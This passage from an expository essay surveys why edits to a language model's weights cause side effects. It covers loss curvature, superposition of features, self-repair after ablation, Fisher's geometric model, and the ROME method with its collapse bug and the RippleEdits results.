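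In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope compares the genome to training code, because both determine how learning works. He compares the connections in a brain to a network's weights, which store what the system has learned. Evolution acts on the genome and can influence a person's knowledge and values only indirectly, while gradient descent changes the weights themselves. Pope likens evolution to someone who wants a plane to land at a particular airport but can only change the shape of its fuselage before takeoff.

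This is a serious objection to predicting an AI system's goals from human evolution, but the optimality challenge assumes only that training moved the weights toward low loss and that someone now wants to change the result. Pope's comparison even makes the challenge more suitable for networks than for humans in some cases. It would be silly to ask why humans did not evolve to know who owns Twitter, because genes do not store such facts, but training does store them in a network's weights. Pope also points out that people today grow up in modern conditions and learn from them, so they are not simply ancestral humans in a new place. But a deployed model whose weights no longer change was shaped by one environment and is used in another.

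Pope's objection does mean that a treatment backfiring in mice is no evidence that a similar-sounding edit will backfire in a network. According to *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, his argument prevents both sides from using the evolutionary example, so each side must base its predictions on how training works.

*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* defends the analogy by listing cases where it holds. For example, training a model to resist adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool it, generally makes it perform worse overall, just as ordinary bacteria outcompete antibiotic-resistant ones where there are no antibiotics. The parallel is good, but a list of known successes is weak evidence that the analogy can predict anything new.

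*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers to dog breeders because developers choose the training text and the rewards. If the comparison is right, value discordance is a weak reason for strengthening a trait that the developers rewarded. The post also concludes that no analogy can replace experiments on trained models.

### Unfinished training and spare capacity

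Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the calculus above holds only approximately. Someone could then justify any edit by claiming that training ended too soon.

Experiments suggest that a model can be hard to change safely even when its training is unfinished. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity on ordinary web text more in models that had trained longer, even though the unaltered models were still improving.

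A related effect appeared in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. A version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one trained on 2.3 trillion, but it was over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. The reversal did not appear in a model with seven billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which studies how small disturbances alter training, also found that longer training can make language models less stable during fine-tuning. In small vision models, longer training had the opposite effect.

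Random noise affects every weight, however, while a careful edit can leave some unchanged. A network may have directions in which the loss hardly curves, so that *H* is close to zero and changing the weights barely raises the loss. If so, it may be able to store another fact without losing what it already knows. That would support the prediction that new facts can be added with little damage, but it would not make false ones safe. Even with extra storage, placing the Space Needle in Rome would conflict with other knowledge that depends on its being in Seattle.

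### Edits that are cheap to try

Doctors need a way to judge a treatment in advance because trials on people are slow and harm may be permanent. An engineer can copy a model, edit the copy and delete it if the edit fails, and can turn steering off at any time. This makes an unanswered challenge a weaker reason not to try an edit.

It still helps to predict an edit's likely side effects before making it. Engineers find only the side effects they test for, and the reason training did not make the change suggests which abilities to test. They also cannot always undo an edit. For example, a company cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

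Because edits take little effort, researchers can also check the heuristic in a way that would be very hard with human patients. They could use one editing method to add thousands of new facts to one copy of a model and thousands of false ones to another, keep the size of the weight changes equal, and compare the damage. If both sets of edits did equal damage, the distinction between new and false facts would not help predict side effects.

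## Why a local change spreads

ROME alters one matrix in one of GPT-J's 28 layers. After the Twitter edit, the model could no longer write a sentence, but other edits made the same way do no visible harm. The harm depends partly on how steeply the loss rises in the direction of the edit and partly on how much the edited knowledge overlaps with other knowledge. Damage can also stay hidden because later parts of the network often offset it.

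### Steep and flat directions

The earlier formula for the loss after a small change δ assumed that the weights *w* were exactly at a minimum. Elsewhere it has one more term:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here *g* is the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each weight. Near a minimum these slopes are close to zero, so an edit still affects the loss mainly through the last term. The diagonal entries of *H* measure how sharply the loss bends when one weight changes alone, and the other entries measure how changing one weight alters the slope for another.

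If a model has only two weights, and the diagonal entries of *H* are 10 and the off-diagonal entries are 9, then changing the weights by *a* and *b* raises the loss by 5a² + 9ab + 5b².

| Change to first weight | Change to second weight | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

Doubling a change quadruples the damage. Direction matters even more in this example, since raising both weights does 19 times as much damage as raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. An editor who must raise the first weight by 0.1 can cut the damage from 0.05 to 0.01 by also lowering the second.

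Using this expansion to predict the damage from changing a trained network goes back to *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990). They wanted to shrink a network that recognized handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights, by deleting the weights that mattered least. Deleting a weight of value *u* means changing it by −*u*, so the predicted damage is ½hu², where *h* is that weight's diagonal entry in *H*. Even for this tiny network, the full matrix has more than six million entries, so they ignored the off-diagonal ones.

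Their predictions were good for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30 percent of the weights. After that the loss rose faster than predicted, partly because the ignored off-diagonal entries became more important and partly because a quadratic formula no longer fit such large changes. In the two-weight example, ignoring the off-diagonal entries gives a predicted loss increase of 0.10 for each of the last two changes, about half the true increase for one and ten times the true increase for the other. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* criticizes ignoring these entries for this reason. It also warns against deleting weights just because they are small, since a small weight can be necessary for a low error.

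Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from a larger version of the network. The squared error on the training data rose tenfold, but the network misread fewer digits in the test set. They concluded that squared error was not the best measure to optimize for this task. In the terms of the optimality challenge, this is value discordance, because the edit increased the error minimized in training but improved the accuracy that mattered to the post office.

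The total loss can also hide large changes in individual abilities. Suppose one weight *w* affects both French and chess, with a French loss of ½(w − 1)² and a chess loss of ½(w + 1)². Training on both gives *w* = 0, where each loss is 0.5. If an editor raises *w* by 0.1, the French loss falls to 0.405 and the chess loss rises to 0.605. The total rises by only 0.01, so perplexity on mixed text would barely change, even though the chess loss has risen by 0.105. The slopes of the two losses cancel at the trained weight, but neither slope is zero, so a small edit raises the chess loss roughly in proportion to the size of the edit rather than to its square.

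Curvature also helps explain why Springer and colleagues found that adding the same random noise to a network's weights did more harm after longer training. The expected increase in loss from small random noise depends on the sum of the diagonal entries of *H*, so their finding suggests that the loss had become more sharply curved on average. But neither *H* nor the average loss is enough to predict which abilities a particular edit will harm, because that depends on how the network stores them.

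### Overlapping features

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. Many features seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. The further the activations extend in the "French" direction, the more strongly the network represents the text as French. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right angles.

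Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that had to store more features than they had dimensions. A network with five features and two dimensions kept only the two most important features when inputs usually contained many features at once. When each feature was rare, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

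The cost of the overlap is easy to calculate. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026), which uses superposition to explain why fine-tuning weakens other abilities, writes the activations as a sum of feature vectors *f*, each multiplied by the strength *a* of that feature. If every vector has length one, reading off feature *i* gives

reading of i = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ cos(fᵢ, fⱼ)

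where the sum runs over all the other features. Everything after *aᵢ* is interference. In normal use it is tolerable because features are rare. If each is active on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the others, any given pair is active together on only one token in 10,000. A nonlinear function can also cut small false readings to zero.

Now imagine four features in two dimensions, with these vectors:

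- French: (1, 0)
- chess: (0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- sarcasm: (0, 1)

The French vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the chess vector, −0.5 with the cooking vector and 0 with the sarcasm vector. Adding 2 units of the French vector therefore raises the chess reading by 1, lowers the cooking reading by 1 and leaves the sarcasm reading unchanged. French and chess are unrelated, and their vectors overlap only because the space has too few dimensions for all the vectors to be orthogonal. Interference is normally limited because each feature is rarely active, but a program that adds the French vector at every token keeps the French feature active all the time. At a high enough steering strength, the false readings become too large for the nonlinear function to filter out.

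Edits to weights spread in a similar way. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, start from the formula behind ROME, which treats the second matrix of an MLP block as a memory that returns a value for each key. If an edit changes the value for key *kₑ* by some vector Δ, the value for any other key *kⱼ* changes by *p*Δ, where

p = (kₑᵀ C⁻¹ kⱼ) / (kₑᵀ C⁻¹ kₑ)

The matrix *C* is built from the keys the model normally produces, and multiplying by its inverse rescales the space so that those keys vary equally in every direction. For the edited key, *p* is 1. If another fact has *p* = 0.05, the edit adds 5 percent of the intended change to that fact's value. The edit leaves a fact's value unchanged only if the fact's key is at right angles to the edited key after rescaling.

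For a single linear layer trained to reduce squared error, *C* is the curvature matrix *H* for each row of weights, so the inverse in the formula keeps the edit small in the steep directions that many existing keys share.

Hu and colleagues then measured *p* between pairs of facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, and found overlap in every layer they examined. Most pairs had values near zero, but a few overlapped strongly, so an edit should leave most other facts nearly untouched and disturb a few badly. The overlap was smaller in larger models, as expected if a shortage of room causes it.

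### Is lack of room to blame?

Two abilities or bodies of knowledge are entangled to the degree that they share structure inside the network. They may share structure because of superposition, or because they have something in common, as chemistry and accounting both require arithmetic. Even a network with unlimited capacity might compute arithmetic in one place and use it for both.

Measurements of overlap often don't distinguish these cases. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) counts two entities as superposed if their representations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer, and notes that unlearning one will then shift the other. This definition helps predict damage, but two members of the same band might meet it even in a network with plenty of space.

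The most direct evidence that overlap causes side effects comes from changing the overlap. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) prove an upper bound on how far an intervention's real effect can differ from its ideal, isolated effect. The part of the bound that comes from the intervention grows with the square of the intervention's size, multiplied by the sum of the squared cosines between the target feature and all the others.

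They then tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few vectors, called features, chosen from a list of 65,536. They retrained the autoencoder with a penalty for overlap between features, inserted it halfway through the model and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and it made interventions more isolated. In one case, they replaced the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua". The model began writing about Aquaman and still calculated correctly that he wrote 624 pages of letters a year.

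This supports the idea that overlap causes side effects, at least for names in word problems. In a controlled unlearning experiment, described in the section on removing knowledge, collateral damage was also greater where entanglement was greater. Neither result shows that the overlaps in an ordinary model are just accidents of how it stores information.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, 2025) found good reason to think that many of them are not. They took a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind to cruel or soft to hard, and looked for the same scales in language models. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and averaged the results to get a direction. Then they moved a word's vector along one direction and asked the model where the word fell on a different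 scale.

When Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a model's representation of "winter" toward "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call winter kind. Across 28 scales, these unintended shifts were proportional to the cosine between the two directions, as the calculation above predicts. The overlaps between directions resembled those in the survey, where people's ratings on different scales also tend to be correlated. Three dimensions captured 40 to 55 percent of the variation in the models' 28 scales. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for 28 directions at right angles, so lack of room cannot explain the overlaps. When the researchers applied a transformation that removes such correlations, the match with human ratings fell by about 20 percent.

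Some of these side effects may therefore come from the aim of an edit rather than the method. A model retrained on texts that praised the beauty of winter would probably also describe winter as kinder. Forcing the two directions apart would isolate the edit better, but it might make the model represent the meaning of "beautiful" less well.

The cosine rule also cannot account for asymmetric side effects, whichever directions are chosen. The cosine from *A* to *B* equals the cosine from *B* to *A*, so equal steering toward each should have equal side effects on the other. But Ong and colleagues found that side effects among their 67 behaviors were often asymmetric, and that existing measures of similarity could not explain the pattern. This makes sense, because the cosine describes only the layer where the program adds the vector. Later layers are nonlinear and can amplify one shift while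 suppressing another.

Overlap between features also makes weights harder to study. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss connections that exist because features share space, not because the connections do useful computation. They see these connections as a central obstacle to getting from explanations of single examples to an understanding of the whole model. Someone who edits a network and checks the change on a few prompts faces the same obstacle, since a connection that is inactive on those prompts may matter on others.

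### When other components compensate

To learn what a component does, researchers often ablate it. They replace its output with zeros, or with its output on an unrelated text, and see how the model's prediction changes. They usually measure this change in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If a component adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, removing it should lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has offset the other 0.3, an effect researchers call self-repair.

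In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers one at a time from a model with seven billion weights while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logits. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the compensation.

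Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller parts and more varied text. An attention block contains several heads, which separately fetch information from earlier tokens. They removed single heads from a range of models with up to seven billion weights. Self-repair was widespread in the later layers but incomplete on average. It also varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the removal.

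Rushing and Nanda identified two reasons why removing an attention head can change a model's output by less than the head's direct contribution, neither of which involves a backup component taking over. The first is normalization. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes larger. They roughly estimate that this makes up for 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. The second is that later components may have been partly canceling the head's effect. For example, if a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

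Other results look more like a true backup. In a common test, GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million weights, should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes an attention head that adds 0.07 to the right name's advantage over the wrong one in the intact model, and 0.21 once the main heads for the task are removed.

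But measurements taken only before and after removal cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a component that always responds in proportion to the signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore reduced the signal in steps. It tested four models, each with seven to nine billion weights, on pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's true-or-false verdict. The study set these neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is the normal activation, 0 carries no information about truth and −1 is the activation for the opposite statement. It then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict.

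For 68 of the 81, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Of the 68 units, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they worked against the main signal and opposed it less as it weakened. One such unit in Gemma 2 went from lowering the verdict's margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the experimenters reduced and then reversed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between, with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. A unit that switched on only after a failure would have given a flat line followed by a jump.

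On this account, apparent repair is the release of opposition that was already present. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the effect, far less than Rushing and Nanda found, although the two studies measured different things. Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task at a single token, and ran a smaller test on the task with Mary and John. Their results show that apparent repair can come from a fixed response, but not that it always does.

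Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested whether compensation depends on model size. Using the same naming task, they removed heads from Pythia models until the direct loss in each was 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, compensated for slightly more than the entire loss. In the largest, with 12 billion weights, about 0.38 logits of the loss reached the output.

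Much of the difference came from heads that reduce the score of the leading answer. In the small model these heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, or a quarter of the right name's advantage, so the score can recover substantially when they subtract less. In the large model they subtract only 0.2. The large model had real backups too, since preventing selected heads from adjusting made the damage 0.30 logits worse, but all the responses together restored much less. In another test, Gupta and colleagues left the heads that retrieve the right name in place but rounded their weights to four bits. In that test, 55 percent of the direct damage reached the output in the smallest model and 91 percent in the largest.

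Model size therefore has two opposite effects on the safety of an edit. Hu and colleagues measured less overlap between facts in larger models, so an edit to a larger model should disturb fewer of them. But on this one task, the larger model was less able to absorb a disturbance. An editor who tests a method on a small model cannot predict whether its side effects will be more or less severe in a large one.

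Compensation can also make the removal of knowledge fail. If two components can each supply a dangerous fact, disabling either one may change almost nothing, and a developer could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Compensation can hide collateral damage in the same way. If two components support an ability that nobody meant to change, disabling either one may be harmless because the other still works, but disabling both can destroy the ability. A feature may also survive inside the network after it stops affecting the output. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies this in a toy network whose features are known exactly, so it is possible to test whether a suppressed feature can be selectively recovered.

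It is puzzling that training would protect a network against damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent sometimes breaks components during training, so a network that can cope would do better. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream may hold a draft of the answer and that each layer corrects whatever errors remain in it, including those an experimenter caused. If most repair happens because later layers normally oppose earlier ones and ease off when those are damaged, training never had to prepare for damage. This opposition may also be useful in normal operation, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that it corrects earlier layers that favor an answer too strongly.

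### Pleiotropy and Fisher's model

Geneticists have long faced the same difficulty of changing one thing at a time, because of pleiotropy, the influence of one gene on several traits. Pan, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse dictionary learning recovers pleiotropy from human cell fitness screens*, analyzed experiments that disabled genes one by one in 675 lines of cancer cells and recorded how well the cells grew. They described the effect of losing each gene as a sum of a few biological functions, using much the same mathematics as a sparse autoencoder. In a separate set of experiments on DNA damage, they got

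H2AFX ≈ 1.4 × homologous recombination + 0.8 × end joining

where H2AFX is a gene involved in repairing broken DNA and the two terms are different ways of repairing it. Among the genes in the cancer data that this approach described well, 53 percent had a substantial effect on at least two functions. The exact share depends on the cutoff, and the method allowed each gene no more than four functions, so it could not have found a gene that affects dozens.

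A gene contributes to several functions, just as a weight in a network contributes to several features, and changing the gene or the weight changes all of them. Pleiotropy need not be an accident, since a gene's functions can be related. Both terms for H2AFX concern DNA repair, much as beauty and kindness are both good qualities.

Ronald Fisher worked out what such connections imply for random mutations in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). In Fisher's geometric model, an organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each of *n* traits, and its fitness falls with its distance *d* from an optimum. A mutation moves the point by a distance *r* in a random direction. If θ is the angle between that direction and the way to the optimum, the new squared distance is

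d² + r² − 2dr cos θ

The mutation helps only if this is less than d², which requires cos θ to be greater than r/(2d). In a space with many dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one has an average of zero and a typical size of 1/√n. The probability that the mutation helps is therefore approximately

1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Very small mutations have almost an even chance of helping. With *d* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, the chance is about 0.31 for 100 traits. For 10,000 traits it is less than one in a million, because a random step almost certainly disturbs the many traits that were already nearly right by more than it improves the rest.

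Changed conditions make improvement easier in this model. If the optimum moves so that *d* becomes 10, the same mutation in 10,000 dimensions again has a 0.31 chance of being an improvement. This illustrates the reasoning behind altered trade-offs, which is that a system is easier to improve the further it is from the best design for its present work.

Fisher's formula assumes that all directions matter equally, which is not true in a neural network, so putting a language model's billions of weights into the formula does not show that every edit must do harm. If only 100 of 10,000 directions affect the loss, a random step of length 0.1 moves only about 0.01 within those 100, and the chance that it helps is 0.48.

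More importantly, an editor chooses directions deliberately. A step of 0.1 straight toward the optimum reduces the distance from 1 to 0.9 in any number of dimensions, and a gradient supplies a direction of that kind. But the gradient reflects only what the editor measured, which may be a single new fact. A deliberate edit can harm the model's other abilities more than a random edit of the same size. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given feature, which fits the finding that random steering vectors do little. By contrast, a vector computed to change a behavior lies along features the model uses, and those are the most likely to overlap with related behaviors. An editor can avoid some of that overlap by also measuring the protected abilities and choosing a direction that leaves them unchanged, as the inverse of *C* does for the keys used to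 compute *C*.

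## Editing one fact

ROME, the best-known locate-then-edit method, uses the inverse of *C* in this way to protect existing knowledge while it changes a single fact. Locate-then-edit methods first find where the network retrieves a fact and then rewrite the weights there.

### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues looked for the place using causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which obscures the subject and makes "Seattle" less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores the activations at one token and one layer to their values from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the answer depends on information in those activations.

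On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring activations helped in two places. The first was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model's answer comes next. The second was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring the most effective single layer recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. MLP blocks accounted for much more of this second effect than attention blocks did.

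Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention blocks later copy the result to the end of the sentence. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines the separate question of whether causal tracing also finds the best place to edit.

### How ROME writes a new answer

ROME changes *W*, the second weight matrix of one MLP block. *W* maps each key vector to a value vector. The key *kₑ* for the edit is the vector of activations that enter *W* at the last token of the subject's name. ROME averages this vector over 50 short random texts placed before the name, so that the edit will work in different contexts.

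Next, ROME keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a new value *vₑ*, a vector that would make the model answer "Rome" if the MLP block produced it. The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower.

The edited matrix *W′* must return *vₑ* for *kₑ* and should otherwise return nearly the same values as before. With the existing keys as the columns of a matrix *K* and their values as the columns of *V*, the task is to minimize the squared error ‖W′K − V‖² on condition that W′kₑ = vₑ. If *W* was already the best fit to the old pairs, the solution is

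W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

Here *C* = KKᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. The numerator of Λ is the new value minus the old one. The denominator scales the update so that the edited key gets exactly the new value. For any other key, the value shifts by the intended change times *p*, the overlap from the previous section, so all disturbed values move in the same direction by different distances.

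Suppose keys have two components, the first usually much larger than the second, and *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An editor changes the value for the key (1, 1). The key (1, 0) shares only the common component, so its value moves by 1 percent of the intended change. The key (0, 1) shares only the rare component, and its value moves by 99 percent. Without *C* in the formula, both would move by 50 percent.

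ROME therefore attaches the new answer to the unusual features of the subject's key, and it most disturbs inputs that share those features. Other sentences about the same subject share them most closely. A transformer like GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its key at the end of "The Space Needle" is the same whether the next words are "is in" or "was designed by". Both sentences get the same new value, so only later computation can prevent Rome from affecting the answer about the architect.

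Editing one fact often affects other facts about the same subject. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, made ROME edits to Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights. After the edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one on 57 percent of other questions about the edited subject, up from 2 percent before. When the question stayed the same but the subject changed, the rate rose only from 10 to 16 percent.

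The usual specificity score misses most of this damage because it measures answers about other subjects. In Meng and colleagues' own test on GPT-2 XL, the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit's false one for 78.1 percent of neighboring subjects before a ROME edit and 75.4 percent afterward. Unrestricted fine-tuning of one layer reduced the figure to 40.4 percent.

### Collapse after one edit

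Yang and colleagues tested how often a single ROME edit makes a model collapse, which they defined as a perplexity above 1,000. They tried each of the 21,919 edits in CounterFact, a collection that Meng and colleagues compiled, starting from the original model each time. GPT-J collapsed 85 times, GPT-2 XL 77 times and Llama 2, with seven billion weights, 21 times. In the worst case, GPT-J's perplexity rose from 50 to about 184,000. Nearly all the subjects that broke the two GPT models were single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft". The edit "Twitter was acquired by Elon Musk" also starts with a one-word subject of this kind.

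In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the same team traced the cause to ROME's code. The formula uses the averaged key throughout, but the code sometimes used the key of the bare name, including once in the denominator. The two keys are usually similar. In GPT models, however, the first token of a text has very unusual activations, so a one-word subject at the start of a prompt has a key quite unlike its average, and the denominator comes close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal ones, which by itself makes an update 240 times as large.

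Llama 2 puts a special marker before every text, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed the marker, editing these subjects broke Llama 2 as well. The researchers did not explain Llama 2's own 21 collapses, which involved names ending in a period.

*Rebuilding ROME* independently identified the same mismatch. Using the averaged key everywhere prevents the collapse. On the edits that had made GPT-2 XL collapse, perplexity stayed below 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. But only 5 percent of those edits took effect, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. Adding random text before the prompts raised the success rate to 100 percent. The corrected code also reduced ordinary spillover. Over 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, it scored 80.6 percent on neighboring subjects, compared with 75.8 percent for the original code.

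A coding error had made the weight changes far larger than intended, so collapse after one edit is poor evidence that networks are fragile. It does show that judging an editing method by its average score is risky, because fewer than 0.4 percent of the CounterFact edits caused a collapse, too few to affect an average much.

### Consequences that do not follow

An edit can also leave the model with contradictory answers. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Rome does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing that completion would require a second edit.

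Cohen and colleagues measured such failures with RippleEdits, a benchmark of 2,000 recent true facts and 2,000 false ones. They tested ROME along with MEMIT, which extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into small edits. They scored only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 percent, depending on the model, method and set of facts.

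When a question used another name for the subject, the models answered correctly at least 87 percent of the time in every setting. They did much worse on conclusions that follow from the edit by a rule, such as who someone's siblings are after an edit changes that person's mother. For GPT-J edited with ROME, accuracy on these was 54 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more of the model's other facts depend on the edited one.

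Cohen and colleagues read 200 cases in each of three models where a ROME edit had failed to spread to related facts. The model kept giving the old answer in only 20 to 27 percent of them. In the rest, it avoided the question or produced something wrong or irrelevant, so the edit had damaged the related facts instead of updating them.

The models could often reason correctly from the same information when it was in the prompt. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, with no change to the weights, beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights. (The next section compares editing with retrieval, which supplies facts in this way.)

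Scores on this benchmark are hard to compare between methods because each method is scored only on its own successful edits. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could therefore score well. When *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 of the edits to several models, between 18 and 99 edits counted as successful, depending on the model and method.

### False facts in the benchmarks

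Every edit in CounterFact replaces a true answer with a false one. Meng and colleagues chose unlikely statements so that the model would not already favor the new answer. That choice is sensible for testing whether an edit works, but it makes the results a poor guide to the side effects of ordinary updates.

Cohen and colleagues point out that moving Rome from Italy to France would also change which country the Colosseum is in and which language people in the city speak. A real update, such as a footballer changing clubs, affects far fewer other facts. A benchmark of false facts therefore probably overstates the damage that true updates cause.

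RippleEdits allows a rough comparison because it contains both kinds of fact. These are the results for GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT:

| Edited facts | Subject's other facts still correct | Conclusions by rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| True and recent | 57% | 22% |
| False, random subjects | 36% | 58% |
| False, popular subjects | 24% | 7% |

The middle column fits the optimality challenge, which predicts that adding new facts to a model can do less harm than adding false ones. But the sets also differ in their subjects and relations, and a recent fact may supply an answer the model lacked instead of replacing an old one. The last column fits no simple rule about truth, since the model handled the consequences of true facts worse than those of false facts about random subjects.

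GPT-J collapsed on 85 edits from CounterFact and on none from ZsRE, an older set of questions and answers. Later work on ROME's code traced the difference to the position of the subject in the prompt. Without that work, the difference might have looked like evidence that false facts break models, although the Twitter edit was true.

### Representation shattering

Nobody can list everything that depends on a fact in an ordinary language model, so Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, invented a small world in which they could. It has 2,048 entities, arranged in three rings with a different random order in each. Each fact is that one entity lies one, two, three or four steps clockwise or counterclockwise from another, which gives eight relations per ring and 24 in all. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, and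 the model's internal vectors for the entities formed rings too.

The researchers then used ROME to change single facts. The edits moved the vectors of many other entities and sometimes destroyed the ring completely. Recall and reasoning also got worse. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering and propose that it explains why edits harm general abilities.

The damage grew with the distance of the edit, which is the number of steps on the ring between the old answer and the new one. On the ring of weekdays, Friday follows Thursday, so an edit that makes Saturday follow Thursday has a distance of one, and an edit that makes Monday follow Thursday has a distance of three. Nishi and colleagues found similar shattering for the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models, and preliminary signs of it for countries and their cities.

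ROME's formula suggests one reason for the effect of distance. An edit shifts every other key's value in proportion to the gap between the edited key's old and new values, and a more distant answer probably needs a larger gap. The design of the rings also matters, because if an edit changes an entity's nearest neighbor but not the entity two steps away, the facts no longer describe a ring.

The falsehood of the edited facts cannot fully explain the distortion, because edits that corrected facts the model had learned wrongly also distorted the vectors. It is unclear how far the result on distance applies to everyday facts, because few of them lie on a ring, and there is no obvious way to count the steps between, for example, Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami.

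### Does editing work at all?

Some critics doubt that editing has a well-defined goal. Nishi and colleagues imagine an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 award for most valuable basketball player to Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether the edited model should still place Jordan's team in that year's finals. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists twelve open problems, several of this kind. It criticizes researchers for treating editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs after learning something new. Many edits have consequences that nobody knows. Some benchmark statements, such as the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, are too vague to have clear consequences. It is also uncertain whether language models have beliefs to edit.

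As with vague unlearning requests, evaluators can't count an edit's side effects if its goal is unclear. This problem is worst for false facts, because evaluators can't look up what else has changed in the world, as they usually can after a true update.

Other critics accept the goal but dispute the reported success rates. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct wrong answers that Llama 2 had given. On average, 38.5 percent of the edits worked, compared with about 96 percent reported in earlier work. The corrected version of ROME reached 58.5 percent and plain fine-tuning 61.1 percent.

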